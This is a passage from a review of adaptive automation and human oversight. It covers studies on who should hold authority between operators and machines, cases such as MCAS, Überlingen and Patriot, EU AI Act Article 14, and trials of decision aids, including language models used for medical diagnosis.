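These averages are hard to use because they combine comparisons with manual work and comparisons with fixed automation. If people score 60 by hand, 70 with fixed automation and 71 with adaptive automation, the adaptive system is 11 points better than manual work but only 1 point better than the fixed system. The average of the two differences, 6 points, describes neither. A designer who already has automation needs to know how adaptive automation compares with fixed automation, but Johnson doesn't report that difference separately. The workload result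 is particularly hard to interpret, since almost any automation that does part of a job should reduce workload compared with doing it all by hand.

Johnson also counts systems in which the user makes the change, so the averages can't show whether the operator or the system should decide. Triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest gains, and those based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent, but the paper gives no separate figures for each type of trigger. It gives the main effects only approximately and doesn't list the 35 studies, so other researchers can't easily check the calculation.

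Almost none of the studies examined skill, and only two tested people on manual work afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. None of the studies measured skill over the long term. These results don't support Johnson's conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation protects skills.

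### Should the system explain itself, and should it ask first?

In their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory recommended that adaptive systems explain their decisions to pilots. The laboratory then tested that advice in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks.

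The computer estimated workload from a model of how much the current tasks interfered with each other, which avoided the problem of interpreting heart rate or pupil size in real time. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the computer picked the task whose automation would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the computer picked a task to return to the pilot. In the voluntary condition, the computer suggested the change through a coloured switch, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the computer made the change and the pilot couldn't reverse it. Pilots worked under each condition with and without a panel that showed the workload estimate and both limits.

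In this table, higher scores are better except for workload:

| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio calls | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
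| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload and harmed multitasking, monitoring and projection, and they recommended hiding it by default. But their averages for multitasking, monitoring of the warning lights and projection were better with the panel shown. They had reversed the signs of the performance scores before the analysis, which might explain the discrepancies for multitasking and monitoring but not for projection. The pilots' own workload ratings did not differ significantly, and only comprehension was better with the panel hidden. Until this contradiction is resolved, the experiment is poor evidence against explaining what the system is doing. The panel also let pilots adjust how the system made its decisions, so any effect might come from the extra control instead of the information.

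The evidence for asking pilots first is more consistent. They handled radio calls better and scored higher on comprehension when they made the switch themselves, with or without the panel. The comprehension result may exaggerate the benefit, because one sample question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people probably remember switches they made themselves. Pilots in the voluntary condition also spent less time looking at the fuel task while the computer ran it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust. But the automation was only meant to score about 80% on that task, so looking at it less isn't necessarily a good sign.

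### Sharing the controls or taking turns

So far, either the person or the machine has had a task at any one moment. Inagaki calls this trading control. They can also share control, which means working on the same function at the same time. A simple form of shared control adds the two inputs together:

combined input = *w* × person's input + (1 − *w*) × machine's input

The weight *w* ranges from 0 to 1. Traded control is the special case in which *w* is always 0 or 1. By this definition, the façade robot's shared mode was closer to traded control, since the person and the robot took turns by stage.

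Suppose a driver turns the steering wheel 4° left to avoid a motorcycle while the car's computer, which hasn't detected the motorcycle, steers 2° right. If the system weights both inputs equally, it commands the wheels to steer 1° left. To get the full 4°, the driver has to turn the steering wheel 10° left. Shared control can make good steering easier when the driver and computer agree, but the driver has to work harder to overcome the computer when it is wrong.

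In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor push on the same steering wheel, and the motor's strength determines how much influence it has. The driver can feel how the machine is steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with traded control in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The 24 participants drove at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

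In traded mode, the driver gained full control by turning the wheel with a torque above 0.2 newton metres, a light push. The automation began to return only after the torque had stayed below that value for more than a second, and its strength then increased gradually. Like a second threshold, this delay is meant to stop control from switching back and forth. A driver who relaxes for a moment may still find the motor steering again, and several participants complained of having to readjust after abrupt changes.

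Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner under shared control, and their peak force was lower. The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret because the researchers detected the reaction differently in the two modes. Under shared control, they counted a reaction as starting when the driver's push opposed the motor's, and a driver already holding the wheel firmly might oppose the motor before noticing the motorcycle. They measured the smallest time to collision the same way in both modes, and it was longer under shared control, but only by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.03).

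Drivers rated the car's understanding of their intentions lower when their steering conflicted more with the motor's. The car followed a fixed path and could not detect their intentions, so these ratings reflect how the steering felt. One participant felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves.

George and colleagues call the results preliminary. The participants were young and couldn't brake, and the researchers had told them that the automation might falsely detect objects and cause a collision. Still, the experiment gives some reason to keep drivers' hands involved when automation can fail without warning.

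### Calling a play

With adaptable automation, a busy operator still has to give instructions. A delegation interface reduces that work by letting the operator call a prepared plan. Designers also speak of a playbook, because the operator calls plans much as a sports team calls rehearsed plays. For example, an operator controlling several uncrewed boats might call "search this bay", choose three boats and mark an area to avoid. The computer then works out the routes and speeds. The operator can also give a smaller order, such as sending one boat to a particular point, and so decides each time how much to delegate.

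Preparing the plans beforehand moves much of the work to a quiet period, which partly answers Rouse's objection. But when no plan fits the situation, the operator still has to give detailed instructions, perhaps with little recent practice.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated version for naval boats. The person sets goals and constraints, the computer chooses a play from the prepared set, and the person has a limited time to veto it. The researchers didn't test this version. They built one interface for the level of automation below it, where the computer proposes tasks, and another for the level above, where the computer creates and carries out tasks to meet the person's goals. Two naval experts tried both interfaces in a scenario with rising time pressure and preferred different levels in different situations.

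The team therefore designed a mixed interface, which two more experts evaluated. The computer gathers and interprets information largely by itself and can carry out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart. Critical actions need a person's approval, and the crew can lock that requirement before the mission so that nobody can switch it off later. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that mixing modes may leave operators unsure who is in control. Four experts can point out such problems, but measuring how often they occur would take an experiment with working crews.

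The rule for critical actions also has a gap. In the detailed design, the computer may proceed once a person approves the action or a visible countdown runs out, so a critical action could go ahead without approval while the operator is busy with another boat.

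## Who has the final say when person and machine disagree

When nobody answers the countdown on the naval boats, the computer acts. This conflicts with the central principle of human-centred automation, a design approach that developed mostly in aviation. According to Inagaki, the principle is that the operator must always keep final authority over the automation. Levels 1 to 5 of the ten-level scale are consistent with this principle, but level 6 is not, because it gives the operator only a limited time to veto the computer's action.

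One reason for the principle is that computers fail, through broken hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer that can fail also has the final say, the operator has to watch it constantly on top of doing their own work.

### When there are only seconds to decide

Inagaki calls the principle reasonable but doesn't think it should always hold. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, but otherwise should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

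Inagaki used a probability model to compare the expected losses after an alert. In the model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate, because stopping may be right at one moment and disastrous a second later. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

A better display might let the pilot keep authority, but when Inagaki and his colleagues tested improved displays, people still decided less accurately than when authority could pass to the computer. Pilots have to interpret the message "Engine failure" under pressure, because it means stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead, but a pilot with one second to obey "Abort" would not have much real authority.

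Inagaki also describes a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. Level 6 automation completed the procedure fastest on average, and level 7 gave the operator the lowest workload. Neither measure accounts for the consequences of closing a valve that should have stayed open.

### An expected-value rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to include both kinds of error. The designer estimates how often the person and the machine would each miss a real failure or respond to a false one, how often failures occur, and what each outcome is worth. A simplified version gives each candidate a score:

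net value = *p* × *h* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a real emergency, *h* is the share of real emergencies that the candidate responds to correctly, and *V* is the loss that a correct response prevents compared with a miss. *f* is the chance of a needless response when nothing is wrong, and *C* is the loss that a needless response causes. The candidate with the higher score gets the authority.

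Suppose the formaldehyde plant has a real loss of tank pressure in one shift out of 100. Stopping the pump in time saves 10,000 units of product, and stopping it needlessly wastes 500. All the numbers here are invented.

| Who decides | Real emergencies caught | Needless stops, per normal shift | Net value per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with two minutes | 95% | 0.1% | 94.5 |
| Operator with ten seconds | 60% | 0.1% | 59.5 |
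| Computer with a good sensor | 98% | 2% | 88.1 |
| Computer with a poor sensor | 98% | 10% | 48.5 |

With two minutes available, the operator should decide whether to stop the pump, because they can check a second gauge and avoid most needless stops. If the tank would fail within ten seconds, the computer should decide, unless its sensor is so poor that it stops the pump needlessly in more than about 7.8% of normal shifts. In that case, the operator is the better choice.

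The frequency of emergencies also matters. If only one shift in 1,000 has a real emergency, the computer with the good sensor scores about −0.2, slightly worse than having nobody respond, while the operator with ten seconds scores 5.5.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites advice from a study of misses and false alarms that automation may suit time-critical failures, while a person should handle most others. This is only a rule of thumb, because a short deadline favours the machine only if its sensor is good enough and emergencies are common enough.

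An average can also be the wrong thing to maximise. An owner who would go bankrupt after losing one tank may prefer the computer despite its many needless stops. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, but applying any criterion requires error rates, which are hard to estimate for rare emergencies.

*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* proposes making a similar comparison repeatedly while a ship is under way. The computer chooses among five modes, which range from only showing information to intervening protectively or handing over to manual control. It picks the mode with the lowest weighted sum of operational risk, the risk of misleading sensor data, the crew's workload and a penalty for switching modes. The designers chose the starting weights (0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, respectively) rather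 than estimating them from real voyages.

### Warning the driver or overruling them

A machine can also warn people or resist what they are doing, without taking the decision away from them. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared these options for cars. If the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react, a warning prevents the crash with probability

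P(car detects the danger) × P(car detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking removes the last factor. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70 for the three factors, a warning prevents about 66% of these crashes and automatic braking about 94%. The calculation assumes that the car's two kinds of detection error are independent.

Some drivers need more than a warning. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. That sample leaves out drivers who reacted in time to avoid a crash, so the share among all drivers in danger must be lower.

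When the road is safe, false warnings and false braking are equally likely in this model because both come from the same detection error. But a false warning is only annoying, while sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. The car could wait longer to confirm the danger. This works better for automatic braking than for a warning, because a warning has to leave the driver time to react.

A driver may also do something dangerous, such as starting to change lanes in front of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, in which the car temporarily stops responding to the driver's steering, from soft protection, in which the wheel becomes stiffer but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents more crashes when the car is right, but soft protection, a form of shared control, lets the driver override the car when it is wrong.

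Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which stopped them from changing lanes, even though the car never made a mistake. They suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. They also note that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If that means the person must always be in control, even emergency braking by the car would be impermissible.

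### Two systems that override pilots

Combat aircraft can have an automatic system to stop them from flying into the ground. According to Inagaki, the system first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up forcefully, the system does nothing more. Otherwise, it takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground, which makes it a level 6 system.

In 2014, the US Air Force began using a system on F-16s that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Two years later, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived at more than 600 knots. The instructor was calling on the radio for the student to recover when the system pulled the aircraft up. The system's developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots.

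The expected-value rule explains why this override works well. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an emergency, and a correct response saves a life and an aircraft. The system also waits until almost the last moment, so it seldom pulls up when the pilot is in control. A conscious pilot can still override it.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS acted without the pilots' approval. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

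In October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with a switch on the control column, but each time MCAS started again a few seconds later. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

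In principle, the pilots still had the final say, because they could cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. A crew had done so on the same aircraft's previous flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and landed safely. In March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also cut the power, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back with the hand-operated wheel. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

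*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) asks designers to let people override or shut down a system, and to make sure that doing so doesn't cause harm. The Ethiopian crash shows why the second requirement is necessary. An override has to work in the situation the automation has already created, which here was a fast aircraft with its stabiliser in the wrong position.

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, and the other two changes make one less dangerous.

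### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend.

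Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The controller repeated his order without knowing what TCAS had advised. The Russian crew followed him and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, and all 71 people on board died.

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) lists the cause as the pilots' decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS. This is accurate but omits the rules on TCAS, which German investigators found to be incomplete and partly contradictory. Inagaki notes that TCAS occasionally gives unnecessary advice, and that pilots may disregard it if they are definitely sure it is wrong. The Russian crew could not have been sure, because the controller had twice told them to do the opposite.

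The two aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed only the controller. The expected-value rule doesn't capture this, because it scores each candidate separately. When two crews must coordinate, they need to follow the same authority, even if it is not always the best one. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. TCAS therefore takes precedence over the controller, but the pilot still flies the aircraft.

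### A minute to question a Patriot battery

Patriot is a US air defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down incoming threats. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, reports that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while running automatically under an operator's supervision. The paper also reports an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in 2003, and attributes them to the system misclassifying what it had detected.

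On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide what to do. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

A minute is long enough to press a button, but the operators also needed a reason to doubt the classification. Radio contact with headquarters or a list of expected friendly flights might have given them one. If the operator's only information is the machine's label, the operator will make the same errors as the machine, and the power to stop a launch adds almost no protection. The risk also discourages a veto, because a crew that wrongly stops the system may be hit by a real missile.

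Hawley and colleagues wanted the army to design equipment, and choose and train operators, specifically for supervising automation. They did not want to return to manual control because they thought modern threats arrived too fast for it.

### Responsibility without authority

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a "responsibility-authority double bind", which arises when a computer offers a solution and a person who remains responsible for the outcome can only accept or reject it. Instead of really judging each solution, the person may accept them all because the consequences of wrongly rejecting one would be too serious, or look for reasons to call the computer unreliable and reject them all.

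When a nurse has to approve every dose from a level 5 infusion pump, the hospital can blame the nurse for approving a wrong dose, or for ignoring the computer if a rejected dose turns out to have been right. A nurse with no time to examine the patient can't guard against both, and approving the dose is easier to defend.

Woods compared this with a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist, who normally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it. A computer takes over much of the decision but none of the responsibility.

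Data & Society, a US research institute, found in a history of aviation autopilots that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as automation took over more of pilots' work. Inagaki and Sheridan warn that having full authority is not enough reason to blame an operator who had too little time.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a way to calculate a person's responsibility from how well the person and the machine each detect problems and how much evidence each requires before acting. If the machine is much better at detection, the person mostly relies on it and has little responsibility by this measure. If the person weighs the costs of errors differently from the way the machine is set to weigh them, they rely on it less, even when it detects problems better. An employer can use the model to see that an operator who signs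 every decision may have had little influence on any of them, though it doesn't determine who should be liable.

### Is there really a human in the loop?

Companies and governments often answer worries about automated decisions by promising a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase often makes a system look safe without describing any working control. They accept it for a remotely controlled robot, where the operator receives information from the sensors and sends instructions to the motors. Most decision systems have no such two-way link, so being "in the loop" may mean only that a person receives information, like someone copied into an email.

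Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to involve a person in name only. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that puts a person into the process may avoid them. They cite the policy researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight rules can make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies escape accountability.

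Their paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how often the promised control is missing. They plan surveys and workplace observations to find out what these people actually do, including how often they overrule the machine. For now, they advise asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that this is a reason to make the duties more specific rather than drop them. A requirement that "a human reviews each decision" is almost impossible to check. If the law instead requires a named person with training, access to the evidence and the power to stop the system, an inspector can check each of these and see how often that person has used the power. A duty to explain a system's limits to its operators would have required the pilots' manual to describe MCAS. An operator without time or independent information can still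 face Woods's double bind under such duties, but it is easier to see how the employer contributed to it.

### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes this more specific approach for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. As appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

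- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For most other systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. A level 6 or 7 system could therefore comply if its overseers could step in effectively.

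The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit checks, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though special rules apply to public authorities.

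Under the amendments, organisations that use high-risk systems must still make sure their overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they mainly bought time.

The delay also leaves time to make the oversight duty more precise. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum share of the machine's errors that an overseer must catch. Legal 500 reports that lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards could require a provider to show that typical overseers, given realistic time and information, stop the system when it is wrong.

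## Solving problems with a machine's advice

The power to overrule a machine is useful only to someone who can tell when the machine is wrong, and that depends partly on what the person was doing before the advice arrived. If software diagnoses sepsis, a nurse who has examined the patient and suspects bleeding has grounds to question the diagnosis. The nurse would have much weaker grounds after spending the same time typing test results into the software. Designers of advisory systems therefore have to make the advice accurate and also decide when it arrives, what form it takes and how much of the problem the person works through.

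### The person as data collector

Woods based his 1985 analysis on an imaginary expert system of the kind companies were under pressure to produce. The user starts a session, and the program asks for one piece of data after another, which the user finds and types in. The program then gives a solution, or several with a likelihood for each. The user accepts or overrides the result, perhaps after asking for a justification. The developers judge the program by how often its solutions are correct.

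This design uses the person as an interface between the program and the world, collecting data for the program and filtering out its bad solutions. Filtering is hard, and the design does little to help. The program chose the questions, so the user may not know what it left out. Woods quotes a description of software that lays out integrated circuits and stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer is supposed to finish the job but doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, and so has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

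A technician who knows how likely each fault is still has to decide what to do. If the program rates one fault at 50% and another at 30%, the technician may want to check the less likely one first because it could start a fire.

A careful user could solve the problem separately and compare answers. Woods called this a redundant design, since the person and the program do the same work, and it doesn't resolve the double bind over responsibility. When users didn't adopt a program's solutions, developers tended to blame the users. One proposal was to let doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought that rejection was very often a symptom of bad design.

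In his alternative, the person stays in charge of the problem and the machine works more like a member of staff. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help with a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually fixed something, but often only the immediate form of the underlying problem. In the better sessions, an experienced user who knew the work to be done talked to a specialist who knew the local system, and the two decided together which facts mattered.

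Woods concluded that people and machines usually have partial, overlapping expertise, whereas the imaginary expert system treats its user as incompetent. A good adviser must be able to answer questions such as what would happen if the user took an action, what side effects it would have and what must be in place first.

He also wanted people to treat a machine's output as evidence, whose strength depends on how readily the machine reports a problem. For example, two hypothetical fault detectors might be equally good at telling faults from normal running but set differently. The first reports 98% of faulty machines but also 33% of healthy ones. The second is stricter and reports 67% of faulty machines and 2% of healthy ones. If one machine in 100 has a fault, a machine reported by the first detector has a 3% chance of being faulty, and one reported by the second has a 25% chance. An operator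 who sees only the word "fault" can't tell which kind of report it is.

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports a study of people working with a real expert system. This appears to be the study that Knee and Schryver describe, in which technicians who only supplied data and followed directions were worse at finding faults than those who took an active part. The active technicians may also have been more skilled, which would exaggerate the benefit of taking part. Randomly assigning people to different designs avoids that problem.

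### Planning a flight around storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three versions of a computer tool for changing a flight's route in the air. Thirty airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots, each used one version. All three versions showed the weather and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The on-request version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both functions and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

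On the first of four flights, all 30 pilots chose to go north of a line of storms. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the on-request and automatic groups took the computer's route. Only two of the ten sketchers did, while six stayed further from the storm. Layton and colleagues, who had asked the pilots to think aloud, traced the difference to one point on the map where sketchers had to choose the next leg. They zoomed in, saw that one option passed close to the storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine.

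Either choice was reasonable on that flight. On the second flight, the computer clearly helped. The pilots could pass north or south of a storm, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

The program treated forecasts as certain, which proved to be a weakness on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together. One sketcher, three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose that route.

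The pilots in the automatic group did consider alternatives to the suggestion. Nine of them worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five sketchers and three in the on-request group. But several rejected a western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third, and went back to the computer's route without asking how reliable the forecast around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots had come to treat the suggestion as the default, so they took any flaw in an alternative as a reason to keep the computer's route.

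Sketching did not guarantee a good plan. One sketcher reached the same bad route by choosing each leg separately, without comparing eastern and western routes. Another went all the way round the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved.

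Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design made four times as many pilots accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, with ten in each group, and chance could easily produce that difference (p is about 0.30 on Fisher's exact test). The differences in route on the first two flights were statistically significant, so the evidence that the design changed how pilots planned is stronger than the evidence that it led them to accept a poor plan. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), the sequel, covers 27 airline dispatchers as well as the pilots. It concludes that an early suggestion can significantly affect how people assess a situation and weigh the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

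On the last flight, the pilots disagreed for good reasons. Going south of an isolated storm used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer, but kept the aircraft out of the storm's likely path. Ten pilots went south, 17 went north and three flew over the storm. A program that gives only its own answer doesn't show users this kind of trade-off.

Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also suggested having it warn the pilot about any route close to a developing problem. They hadn't tested either idea, and they expected some pilots to consider only the options on the screen.

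### Letting the person go first

The person can also reason first and have the computer comment. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes a critiquing system as a program that takes a problem and the user's partial or final solution, and returns a critique. Such a program can work with limited knowledge, because it may detect a mistake in the solution to a problem it couldn't solve alone.

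Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic for blood-bank technologists. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to find out whether the patient has antibodies that would attack certain donated red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with donor cells whose markers are known and looks for a reaction. Here is a much simplified, invented case with two markers:

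| Donor cell | Has marker K | Has marker E | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Cell 2 has K and did not react, so the technologist rules out an antibody to K. An antibody to E explains all three results. If the technologist crosses out E by mistake, a critiquing program can immediately flag the error and point to cell 3. An answer-first program would display "antibody to E" and leave the technologist to check it.

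Technologists who used the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than a control group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). A fuller 1999 report of this work found that the critic also helped on a case that its knowledge didn't fully cover. These results don't show whether the critic was better than an answer-first program, because the control group used neither.

A critic can also fail when its rules are incomplete. A weak antibody may produce no visible reaction, so in a real case an antibody to K could be present even though cell 2 did not react. A critic without a rule about weak antibodies would give no warning when the technologist ruled out K, and the technologist might take the lack of a warning as confirmation.

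The designs differ in what they leave the person to do:

| | Answer first | Critique afterwards | Tools for exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Supplies what the machine asks for | Chooses what to look at | Chooses among the machine's displays |
| Finding a solution | Reads the machine's solution | Works one out | Tries several while the machine calculates the results |
| Checking it | Looks for faults in someone else's answer | Responds to objections | Compares the results |
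| Where it breaks | A poor answer becomes the default | Silence passes for approval | The person misses a good option or important data |

An answer-first design makes most sense when there are too many options for a person to search and the machine is rarely wrong. A critic works only if the person can produce a solution for it to criticise, so it suits a trained technologist better than a patient. Exploring takes time, which the pilots in the experiment had but a pilot whose engine fails on the runway doesn't.

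### Doctors and language models

A language model can fill any of these roles depending on what the user types, so much of the design is up to the user. A doctor, for example, can ask for a diagnosis, paste in a draft and ask what is wrong with it, or ask which test would distinguish between two possible diseases.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, not significantly different from the others' 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had given it each case in full with a carefully prepared prompt, while the doctors who used it decided for themselves what to ask and what to believe.

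Later trials found more benefit. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about what to do next for a patient, which often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, about the same as the model alone, and doctors without it scored 35.7%. Those with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, so some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer.

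Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the order of advice directly. Their customized version of GPT assessed each case separately from the doctor, then commented on where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own and some saw it afterwards. Average scores were 85% when the model's opinion came first, 82% when the doctor's did and 75% with conventional sources. The model alone scored 90%. The differences between 82%, 85% and 90% were not statistically significant.

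This seems to conflict with the flight-planning results, where the computer had too much influence when it went first, but the cases were different. A doctor who leans towards a model that scores 90% will usually benefit, whereas the researchers chose the route to San Antonio because the computer's advice was bad. A trial would have to compare the two orders on cases that the model gets wrong to show whether the order matters for doctors. Both groups of doctors also had to commit to their own assessment and then read about the disagreements, which may matter more than who goes first.

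*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had a critic based on a language model. The tool read their notes during the visit and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for optional advice and red for something they had to look at before going on. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. The study is unusual in testing a critic on real patients with a clinician's normal workload, though OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped to run it.

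### Where the information gets lost

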